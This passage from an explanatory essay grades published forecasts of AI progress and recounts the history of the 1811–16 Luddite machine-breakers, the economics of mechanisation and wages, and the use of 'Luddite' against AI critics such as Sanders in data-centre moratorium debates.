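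Each side makes the same mistake as the fifth step of the exponential argument by explaining why the other believes something instead of addressing whether it is true. In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil blames "scientist's pessimism", researchers' tendency to dwell on the difficulties in front of them. Pavón begins his reply by saying that Shumer undoubtedly used AI to write the essay, but that would not make the essay wrong. Both men then give actual arguments, and readers would lose nothing by skipping these remarks.

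### Whose forecasts came true?

A better way to settle the argument is to compare predictions with what happened. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends writing predictions down, because people who fail to imagine exponential growth may later forget that they failed. The comparison is fair only if nobody chooses the predictions after seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could make boosters look foolish by citing Musk's many missed dates, or sceptics by citing one who said in 2021 that computers would never write working programs. Using complete lists of predictions avoids this problem.

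Kurzweil published lists of predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to grade the book's 2009 chapter, and they found a little under half of the predictions true or partly true. For Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, volunteers judged about a quarter true or partly true and about two-thirds false or mostly false. By his figure of 25 years, self-replicating nanomachines should also exist by now, but nobody has built one.

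*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes AI research automating itself within a few years. They graded themselves more severely in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The paper covers their predictions for the whole year, not just the successes. Still, 2025 was the easiest year to forecast, since the scenario's most dramatic events come later.

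The best comparable record for cautious forecasters comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events, to forecast scores on three AI tests and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred a probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but we can't tell from their answers whether they misjudged how fast AI was already improving or expected the improvement to slow.

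In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted that in 2020 forecasters on the site Metaculus expected AGI in about fifty years, but by the end of 2024 they expected it in 2031. By July 2026 their forecast had moved back to October 2032, so the expected wait had barely shortened in a year and a half. Metaculus's definition of AGI is demanding, and includes being able to direct the assembly of a complicated model car. Forecasters have changed their minds, but nobody can tell whether they were right to until AGI arrives.

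For most people in the public argument, nobody has graded a complete list of their predictions, so the table gives one prediction each. Every prediction either has a date that has passed or makes a claim that later results could contradict. Amodei made his at the Council on Foreign Relations, Altman's is from his blog post *Reflections*, and Marcus's is from his list of predictions for 2025. The last two predictions concern tests designed to be hard for AI. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, and the organisers of the ARC Prize launched a contest to solve them. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and the mathematician Terence Tao commented on it before its launch.

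| Forecaster | Prediction | Why this one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve | His best-known prediction to fall due | Late: Anthropic put its own share at over 80% in May 2026 |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | His main business forecast for the year | Mostly missed outside software |
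| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Models work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | The first of his three to fall due | Met on METR's 50% measure |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents are hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Same month and subject as Altman's | Mostly right, though coding was a large exception |
| ARC Prize, June 2024 | Progress towards AGI has stalled | The claim that launched the contest | Overtaken: OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% six months later |
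| Tao, November 2024 | The hardest problems resist AI for "several years at least" | The best-known expert estimate at launch | Overtaken in under two years |

Some of these results are debatable. Altman hedged his forecast with "may", and the evidence against it is mainly the survey in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity. Schrittwieser's forecast succeeded only if METR's horizon is read as time worked unattended, which the horizon does not measure. Tao is not an AI sceptic, and he was estimating, as an expert, how hard the problems were.

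AI models have overcome each new test faster than the last. In March, the best score on the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same month, it scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI paid for much of the original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to many of its problems, which is a reason for some caution. But sceptics can no longer cite either test as evidence that progress has stalled.

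At least one critic has admitted being wrong about coding. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post attacking the use of METR's trend to justify short timelines, later gained a note that begins, "It looks like I was wrong!" Other critics reply that they had doubted only larger language models, and that the systems that passed the tests use new methods. That is a fair defence of Marcus, who had long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic tools, but it becomes an excuse if critics label every method that works as new after the fact. Boosters can likewise excuse any missed date with Kurzweil's remark that people overestimate the short term and underestimate the long term.

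Predictions with numbers are harder to excuse when they fail. Marcus expected Mythos to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online freelance work AI can complete. Schrittwieser expects at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. Kurzweil's best-known forecast is for 2029, when he expects AI to "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

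## Who were the Luddites, and how did their name become an insult?

Calling a sceptic a Luddite implies that he or she opposes progress without understanding it, which is a different criticism from saying that events have proved the sceptic's forecast wrong. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Many of them worked with machines every day, and they had specific complaints about pay, standards and jobs. They had good reason to fear for their trades, although industrialisation eventually made British workers much richer.

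### Three trades and their machines

The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, attacked a knitting machine with a hammer after his master reprimanded him. Nobody has shown that he existed. Their unrest began among Midlands knitters in 1811 and spread north to two other trades.

| Region | Workers | Main targets | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and its neighbours, from 1811 | Framework knitters, who made stockings and lace | Frames of employers who underpaid, and extra-wide frames | Wage cuts, shoddy goods, untrained labour |
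| Yorkshire, from January 1812 | Croppers, who raised and trimmed the surface of woollen cloth | Shearing frames and gig mills, which did this work mechanically | Loss of skilled jobs |
| Lancashire, from spring 1812 | Cotton handloom weavers | Steam-powered looms | Falling pay and competition from factories |

The stocking frame was already more than two centuries old, and most knitters rented theirs from hosiers, the merchants who sold the stockings. In a letter of February 1812, transcribed in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate wrote that in many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work, and some hosiers had offered them jobs at reduced prices. Hosiers who still paid the usual rate were undersold in London, and corn was also scarce. Disguised men then broke the frames of the hosiers who underpaid, along with frames built wider than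 the old ones. They seldom touched other property, and when one of them carried off some cloth, somebody returned it the next day.

With a wide frame, an employer could produce a broad sheet of fabric to be cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. Knitters complained that these stockings fell apart and ruined the trade's reputation. Luddites also wanted minimum wages and a ban on flooding their industry with workers who had not served an apprenticeship, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*.

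The Luddites did not always choose their targets carefully. In January 1812, masked men with pistols and hammers entered George Ball's house near Nottingham, struck him and broke five frames. According to the reward poster, all five were working at full price. Ball's workmen signed a statement that they had no complaint against him, though they depended on him for work and might have signed anyway.

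In Yorkshire, a servant at Linthwaite described a raid by thirty or more men with blackened or disguised faces. They broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the premises if they found machinery there again. In Lancashire, a crowd attacked Daniel Burton's steam-loom factory at Middleton in April 1812. According to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005), five people died and eighteen were wounded before a group of coal miners returned to finish the attack. Power looms did not threaten miners' jobs, so hostility to the factories must have extended beyond the weavers.

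Horn estimates that the Midlands Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames in at least 100 attacks. The first outbreaks in the three regions caused perhaps £100,000 of damage. Frame-breaking broke out again in the winter of 1812–13, in 1814 and in 1816, and died out early in 1817.

### Petitions, soldiers and hangings

Textile workers had tried legal methods first. A law of 1563 allowed magistrates to fix wages, and other old statutes regulated apprenticeship and some machinery. Workers petitioned Parliament to enforce or replace these protections, but it banned trade unions in 1799 and rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808. After that defeat, weavers at Royton in Lancashire issued a handbill blaming their distress on the war with France and promising never to support "any illegal measure". Parliament removed the remaining protections in the woollen industry in 1809,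 and in 1814 it abolished the apprenticeship rules and the magistrates' power over wages. Luddites kept petitioning and protesting publicly while they broke machines, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*.

The government sent 12,000 troops against them in 1812. Historians often point out that this was more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, but his army there was several times larger by 1812. In March 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking or lace frames a capital offence. The following January a special court at York tried more than 60 men, and 17 went to the gallows, three for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall and the rest for attacking a mill or raiding houses for weapons and money. Across the country, courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812–13. Horn counts only two people killed by the Luddites and the Captain Swing rioters combined.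 (The latter were farm labourers who broke threshing machines around 1830.)

### Bargaining or resistance to machines?

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot", a way to put pressure on employers before effective trade unions existed. He was attacking historians' long-held view of the attacks as a blind outburst, and quoted a 1950 history that called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", after a French peasant revolt. Knitters worked in scattered cottages without strike funds, and a hosier could easily replace them, but a replacement could not use a broken frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham observed that knitters were simply striking against one firm, where most of the men owned their own frames. He thought destroying frames was perhaps the most effective weapon against firms that rented them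 out.

E. P. Thompson gave the Luddites a larger political role in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), written to rescue them from the "enormous condescension of posterity". He saw them as defending customary rights that the government was dismantling for the benefit of employers, and he believed that England could have had a revolution. There is less evidence of organised conspiracy than of shared anger. Nottingham's magistrates searched constantly for organisers from other towns and reported no sign of any.

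Other historians, such as David Landes and Joel Mokyr, put more weight on what mechanisation achieved. Horn criticises them for treating the Luddites as a small obstacle or a last-ditch effort with little chance of success. He points out that Lancashire crowds smashed another 1,000 looms in 1826. He adds that in France, where machine-breaking accompanied the Revolution of 1789, fear of the crowd discouraged manufacturers from mechanising. If he is right, the Luddites lost partly because the British state used soldiers to protect machine owners, not only because the machines were better.

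Hobsbawm's account fits the Midlands best, although he went too far in saying that the movement there was not directed against new machinery, since the magistrate's letter mentions the wide frames. In Yorkshire the croppers wanted to be rid of the shearing frame because it made their skill unnecessary, and better wages would not have solved that problem. Hobsbawm recognised this second kind of machine-breaking but stressed how selective it was. Printers caused little trouble over power presses after 1815. In the riots of 1778–80, Lancashire crowds spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. The Luddites opposed some machines but not machinery in general, so it is misleading to say, as their modern defenders sometimes do, that they had nothing against machines.

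### The Luddite fallacy

Economists use the term *Luddite fallacy* for the inference that, because a machine destroys jobs in one trade, it will cause lasting unemployment overall. The mistake is to ignore what happens to the money the machine saves. A writer signing as "An Old Weaver" already made this reply in a Manchester handbill of March 1812, arguing that cheaper thread makes cheaper cloth, so customers buy more of it and weavers get more work. He compared the rioters to Thames ferrymen who protested against a new bridge, and asked, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?"

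The history of spinning supports him. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour early in the eighteenth century and 300 hours by about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Cheap, plentiful yarn created well-paid work for handloom weavers, and many former spinners became weavers.

Weavers had no similar alternative when their own pay collapsed. Their average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while cotton factory workers earned about 120 throughout. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Witnesses who wanted help from Parliament had reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson find the same collapse in other records. Some weavers refused to give up their independence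 for factory discipline. Many could not move into factory work because the factories did not expand fast enough to employ them until the 1820s.

The power loom explains only part of this early fall. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers in the cotton trade. Weaving was easy to learn, so the good years had drawn in many people, and the war disrupted exports. Most of these weavers kept working and suffered more from low pay than from unemployment, so counting jobs alone would not have shown how machinery affected them.

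### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, had once accepted the handbill's argument. He imagined a machine that let the same workers make four times as many stockings when customers wanted only twice as many. Half the workers would lose their jobs, but he reasoned that the owner would use the capital that had paid them to employ people elsewhere. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew the claim in a new chapter of his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

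His counterexample is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves £2,000 profit. One year the capitalist has half of the workers build a machine while the rest keep producing goods. The machine and the goods are each worth £7,500, so the total is still £15,000. But after taking the usual £2,000 from the goods, the capitalist has only £5,500 left for wages. The capital is still worth £20,000 and can still earn £2,000 a year, but the money available to employ people has fallen by 58%.

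Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". His example assumes that a capitalist suddenly introduces a machine and pays for it with money that would have gone on wages. Ricardo said that real inventions arrive gradually and that higher profits would in time pay for new jobs. He did not accept the Luddites' remedy of breaking machines, because he thought a country that discouraged machinery would drive capital abroad and lose even more work.

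Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a firm's demand for labour depends on how much one more worker would add to output, not on output per worker. If a mill replaces 90 of its 100 workers with machines and produces as much as before, output per worker rises tenfold, but hiring an eleventh person might add almost nothing. Wages are more likely to rise if new technology also creates new tasks for people, or if other industries expand. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains, which British workers without votes or legal unions lacked.

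### How long did wages lag behind output?

Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but real (price-adjusted) wages rose by only 12%, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen argues that new technology raised the demand for capital and therefore profits, which owners reinvested until there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) restates the finding and adds that wages also became more unequal during the pause.

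Economic historians dispute the size of the gap. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects the 46% to 39% and finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Because the prices of manufactures such as cotton cloth fell faster than workers' living costs, wages roughly kept pace with the value of what the country produced, even though they bought workers less than that suggests. Crafts attributes slow wage growth mainly to slow productivity growth at a time of rapid population growth. Estimates of the rise in real wages from 1780 to 1840 range from Allen's 12% to the economic historian Gregory Clark's 46.5%. On Clark's figures, workers gained more than their share, but Allen and Crafts both find his estimates unconvincing.

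A handloom weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 54 by 1840, when average wages were only beginning to catch up with output. His grandchildren and everyone who bought cheap cloth benefited, but that did not restore his income. Anyone in 1812 who predicted permanent mass unemployment was wrong, but the Luddites' recorded demands were mostly about their own pay and trades, which long-run national averages don't measure.

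### From a name to an insult and back

Victorian writers helped to make the Luddites a symbol of backwardness. Hobsbawm argues that Manchester's manufacturers liked to think of themselves as heroes, and that admirers such as Samuel Smiles exaggerated the riots the manufacturers had overcome. Some early critics of the Luddites had been more respectful. In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett told them in an open letter that wages saved by machines would be spent on other labour. But by 1831 he was arguing that farm labourers should thresh by hand, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*.

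In his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures*, the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" because, he said, they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. Snow had a serious argument, that industrialisation was the only hope of the poor. But his phrase made Luddism a temperament rather than something workers did in a dispute over their livelihoods, so people could dismiss a Luddite's objections without answering them.

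The American novelist Thomas Pynchon replied in 1984 with an essay in the New York Times, *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?* He pointed out that the stocking frame was old technology by Ludd's time. He thought people resented machines because the machines concentrated wealth in few hands and could put many people out of work. He traced the same resentment through *Frankenstein* and later fiction, and predicted that the next great challenge would come when artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged.

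Some activists then adopted the name. *Afraid you'll lose your job to ChatGPT?* (Maynard, 2023) reports that in 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published a neo-Luddite manifesto, which compared its supporters to the early Luddites as people trying to protect their livelihoods, communities and families. She denied opposing technology as such, but wanted to dismantle whole branches of it, including computers and television. In 1995 the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who had smashed a computer on stage, bet Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine $1,000 that industrial civilisation would collapse by 2020. The editor they had chosen as referee ruled that Sale had lost.

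These efforts did not stop people from using the word as an insult. Griffin describes it as "steeped in scorn", and Bowman's *Get with the times* (2026) still calls it an often derogatory term for technophobes. People also jokingly call themselves Luddites. Maynard's example is someone who cannot work out how to send emojis, whereas a cropper's livelihood depended on his skill with the tools of his trade.

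## Who is called a Luddite in the AI debate, and is the charge fair?

Opponents have used the word "Luddite" against Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Senator Bernie Sanders and thousands of people who oppose data centres. Some of these people fear that a superintelligence will escape human control, while others object to job losses or to the electricity and water that AI uses. The word fairly describes anyone who openly wants to hold AI back. It is a much weaker reason to think them wrong, because it relies on a comparison between AI and the power loom that accusers seldom defend.

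### An award for Musk and Hawking

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, ran an annual Luddite Award for what it considered the year's worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2015) wrote that modern Luddites had given up sledgehammers for "something much more powerful: bad ideas". In December 2015 it invited the public to choose among ten nominees, including campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that banned red-light cameras, and the paper industry, which was resisting electronic labels. "Alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" won with 27% of the vote, and ITIF (2016) named Musk and Hawking among them.

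ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said of the winners, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He complained that talk of doom would frighten politicians and the public into supporting less AI research. He found this ironic in Musk's case, since hardly anyone was investing more in the field.

The think tank ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015). That definition fits the winners poorly. Gizmodo Australia traced the nomination to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories wanted oversight so that AI would benefit society. Ten days before ITIF published its list, Musk and others had announced the founding of OpenAI, so his alarm about AI led to more AI research. The previous year's main winners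 were the states that stopped Musk's own car company, Tesla, from selling directly to customers, as ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* points out.

ITIF's prediction that fear would deprive AI of funding looks poor ten years later. By December 2025, investors were putting about $7 trillion into AI infrastructure, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* (2025), though they might have invested even more without the warnings.

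### Sanders and the data centres

Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, attracted the label in October 2025 after he and Democratic colleagues on a Senate committee published a report warning that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. Pethokoukis (2025), a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, called the analysis a gimmick or, less charitably, "Luddite legerdemain". He objected that committee staff had asked ChatGPT which job tasks AI could automate, then treated its answers as evidence that people would lose their jobs. The objection is sound, but it does not depend on the word "Luddite".

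On 16 December Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centres to "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Thubron, *Bernie Sanders calls for a pause on new AI data centers*). He was probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). The columnist Rich Lowry wrote in *The Bernie Sanders plan to sabotage the future* that the proposal might be the "most poisonously stupid idea of the year". Musk, who had jointly won the Luddite Award a decade earlier, called "takers like Bernie" cowards with no sense of adventure.

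Musk's remark appears in Hot Air's *Socialists Are the New Luddites* (2025), a conservative blog post that is much friendlier to Sanders than its title suggests. The blogger agrees with Sanders about the danger to jobs and grants him "a legitimate point", because people who know AI well, including Musk, also expect it to replace many workers. But the blogger objects that China would not stop while Americans held a long conversation.

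The Washington Post's editorial board joined in the following February, writing that a national ban "would make the Luddites look good". Nichols quotes this line in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the editorial also accused politicians of "fearmongering" about water and said Sanders should be ecstatic about how much AI could help workers. Sanders replied that Jeff Bezos owns the Post and that Amazon, which Bezos founded, planned to spend $200 billion on AI and robotics. Bezos's ties to both companies are a reason to check the editorial's claims, but they do not refute them.

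Later that month, after Denver announced a moratorium of its own, Sanders said that people no longer saw his proposal as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea". In the same statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he complained about data centers' effects on land, water and electricity bills, predicted the loss of tens of millions of jobs, and cited experts who fear that AI could become smarter than people and escape their control. This makes him both a present-harms critic and a risk-warner. Denver's decision is evidence against calling his idea fringe, but not against calling it Luddite, since the original Luddites also had plenty of local support.

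In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centres, the first to cover a whole state. The Washington Examiner's *Luddites are winning the data center debate* (2026) applied the name to environmental campaigners who had earlier fought pipelines, power plants and fracking. It disputed their claims with figures showing, for example, that electricity prices in Virginia, where data centres use the most power, had risen only as fast as the national average. ITIF had used the word for people who feared AI, but the Examiner used it for people worried about water and farmland and called worry about AI itself "perfectly legitimate".

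### Friedberg's forecast and Goedecke's engineers

On the business podcast All-In, David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, called the forecast that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". Bowman quotes the remark in her NPR report on the word "Luddite".

Today's employment figures could disprove a claim that AI has already put most people out of work, but they can disprove a forecast about the next decade only if that decade resembles the last few years. Anyone who assumes it will is extrapolating in a straight line, which is what boosters accuse sceptics of doing. The forecast also has supporters whom few people would call Luddites. Amodei, whose company sells AI, said in May 2025 that the technology could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%.

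The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a different charge against colleagues who have taken up the Luddites' cause. *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that programmers have always made their living by automating other people's work, including that of travel agents, typists and record-shop staff. He compares them to the mechanics who built the power looms rather than the weavers who lost their trade to them. He adds that those mechanics lost their own trade about fifty years after the Luddites, when improved machines let unskilled men and boys do their work. When the mechanics protested, the Times called their complaint "merely the cry of the handloom weavers".

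He accuses his colleagues only of inconsistency. He does not claim to know whether technology does more good than harm, he accepts that people have many other reasons to dislike AI, and he exempts engineers who never profited from automation. So even if he is right about his colleagues, they may be right to fear losing their jobs.

The charge of inconsistency is only partly convincing. An engineer who cheerfully automated travel agents' jobs and now calls programming sacred should explain the difference. But Goedecke himself mentions that the engineer behind VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, agonised over its effect on bookkeepers, so some engineers had doubts long before their own jobs were at risk. Goedecke also says that engineers who think they wronged other workers ought in fairness to automate themselves. But if it was wrong to automate those jobs without helping the workers,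 doing the same to programmers would repeat the wrong, and it would be fairer to help both groups.

### The argument from earlier machines

Behind the insult there is often an argument from analogy.

1. People feared that earlier machines would do lasting harm, and they were wrong.
2. The fear of AI is like those fears.
3. So the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* comes close to making the charge outright. It describes Sanders's warning about jobs as an argument "as old as the Luddites smashing looms" and says that every major advance since has provoked the same fear. The economist Michael Strain (2023) gave senators a more careful version of this argument. He traced fears of technological unemployment back to the Luddites and called those fears overblown, but he expected generative AI to have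 a profound effect on what workers do and recommended policies to support workers.

The first premise is right about lasting mass unemployment, which mechanisation did not cause, but wrong about the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed and did not recover. Travis Fisher of the libertarian Cato Institute leaves them out when he says, in National Review's *The Free-Market Case for Data Centers*, "We didn't get poorer when machines started doing manual labor". His claim is true of the population over several generations, but not of weavers in 1820.

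A list of technologies that people feared needlessly will make any new fear look foolish, but a list could just as easily include asbestos and leaded petrol, whose critics were right. One Hot Air post compares AI to the loom in its title, but its closing argument compares AI to nuclear weapons, which few people think it was foolish to fear.

Even if every past fear of mass unemployment had been wrong, the next one could be right. Suppose people had feared permanent mass unemployment after each of ten earlier inventions and had been wrong every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a past record, gives the next such fear a 1/(10 + 2), or about 8%, chance of coming true. The rule assumes that the new case is like the old ones and that nothing else is known about it. Under those assumptions, the record is a good reason to expect that most people will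 still have work, but an 8% chance of mass unemployment would justify preparing for it.

The record of past false alarms is even weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction. Survivors looking back would find only false alarms, whether the danger had been small or fairly large, because nobody would be left to look back if one of those fears had come true.

The second premise depends on what AI turns out to be. A power loom could weave, but it could not keep accounts, drive a cart or do the new jobs that cheap cloth helped to create. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages are more likely to rise when technology creates new tasks for people. Amodei thinks AI differs because it is "a general labor substitute for humans" and could take over the new tasks too. The loom is a poor guide if he is right, but a much better one if AI remains good at some things and unreliable at others, as timeline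 sceptics expect. The analogy therefore cannot settle the dispute about AI's future, because people must take a side in that dispute to judge whether the analogy holds.

AI may also differ from a loom in its effect on invention. In testimony to a Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) distinguished technologies such as the lightbulb, which permanently raise output per hour but stop adding to growth once everyone has them, from those that improve the process of discovery. Looms were not used to design better looms, so the history of weaving is a poor guide to a technology that might speed up research, for good or ill.

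How much the comparison helps depends on which fear it is supposed to answer.

| Fear about AI | What happened with earlier machines | What follows for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting mass unemployment | Most displaced workers or their children found other work | Some reassurance, if people can still do tasks that AI cannot |
| Ruin of particular trades | Handloom weavers lost most of their income | The fear is reasonable |
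| Higher bills and water shortages near data centres | Varied with the place and the machine | Only local measurements can settle it |
| Loss of human control | No loom could plan or pursue a goal | Almost nothing |

Often, though, people use the label without making an argument. In Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?*, Steven Vallas, a sociologist of work, calls "Luddism" a "cudgel used to tarnish critics of technology". One way to tell an argument from an insult is to remove the word and see what remains. Pethokoukis would still have his objection to the ChatGPT method, and the Examiner would still have its point about electricity prices, but nothing would remain of the Post's line about making the Luddites look good.

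### The best case against delay

People who use the label do have a serious argument that slowing AI would be costly. If AI would raise American output by 1%, each year of delay would cost about $300 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion, and any medical or scientific advances from AI would come a year later. ITIF's *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025) made this kind of argument. It agreed with Sanders that the federal minimum wage was far too low, but argued that wages grow slowly because productivity does, and that he wanted to obstruct the most promising way to raise both. Bolt's *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (2026) reported that Sanders acknowledged this risk in November 2026, though Bolt writes for Townhall, a conservative site hostile to him.

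Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. If a disaster would cost $30 trillion, a year's pause that made it one percentage point less likely would save an expected $300 billion, which equals the cost of the pause in the example. Advocates of a moratorium seldom estimate how much it would reduce the risk, and opponents often count the cost of delay as if it had no benefit.

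A moratorium in one country might have little benefit if the work moved elsewhere. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, made this case without insulting his opponents. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026) argued that no amount of regulation would stop AI and that slowing down would let China write the rules. This objection is strong against a pause by America alone but weaker against a pause that both countries agree to and can verify. It also gives no reason to think AI is safe. Hot Air's version assumes that AI is dangerous, since it is based on fear of what a police state would do with the most powerful AI in the world.

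Some opponents of AI do reject the technology on any terms. When Seattle stopped accepting applications for data centres that draw more power than about 16,000 homes, councilmember Debora Juarez said she would halt AI and data-centre development entirely if she could, according to *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), a Seattle Times opinion piece against the measure. The Luddite label fits her remark by ITIF's definition. By August, Sanders had moved on to the idea of halting AI technology. Ocasio-Cortez, his ally on data centres, kept her distance from the idea, and her chief of staff declined to comment, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported. An essay in UnHerd (2026) goes further and attributes to the "anti-development Left" a belief that technological civilisation is bad and nature good. That may describe some campaigners, but a person can oppose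 a data centre simply because of an electricity bill.

The accusers can also point out that a small group with much to lose may block something that would benefit many people a little. ITIF's nominees for 2015 included governments that had protected taxi drivers from car-sharing services. Suppose that each year a new service would cost 1,000 drivers $5,000 each and save 500,000 passengers $20 each. Passengers would gain $10 million and drivers would lose $5 million, but each driver would have far more reason to organise, so the drivers may block the service.

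This is a real problem, but it applies to both sides. A few AI companies and their investors stand to make enormous profits, while higher electricity prices or a small risk of catastrophe would be spread over everyone. By the same reasoning, we should expect the companies to be better organised than the public. And if passengers gain more than drivers lose, they could compensate the drivers and still be better off. Many critics of AI are asking for something like this.

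### Objections to owners, pace and safety

The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 proposes a conditional pause. It would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres only until Congress passed wider AI legislation, according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), which opposes the bill. The conditions include a federal review of AI products before sale, a share of the gains for workers, and protection from higher electricity prices. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the senator's office called it a "reasonable pause". Critics may doubt that Congress would ever meet the conditions, in which case the pause would work as a ban. That objection concerns how the bill would operate, not whether its sponsors hate machines.

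Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* argues that the bill was far too weak because it would leave AI under corporate ownership, and imagines equals owning and managing the technology together. Other critics dislike how companies behave. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues against moratoriums but traces much of the opposition to secrecy about new projects and declining trust in large technology companies. Greater openness might satisfy some of these opponents, but it would not reassure people who fear superintelligence.

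Sanders's critics on the left disagree with him about the danger itself. Marx (2026), in The Nation, accuses him of responding to "deceptive narratives floated by the industry" and prefers Ocasio-Cortez's choice of advisers. Many on the left dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that helps technology companies by exaggerating the power of their products. But Leigh Phillips argues in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the dangers are real and that organised labour and state regulation should confront them together.

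*Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* also argues that the moratorium is a mistake, although its author warns of AI's risks and wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The author fears that opponents will use the bill to portray all AI regulation as "left-wing populist environmentalism dressed up in safety language", which would make later proposals to control computing power harder to pass. Calling Marx, Phillips, Sanders and this author all Luddites hides their disagreements about whether AI is powerful, what is wrong with it, and what anyone should do.

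### Taking the name or refusing it

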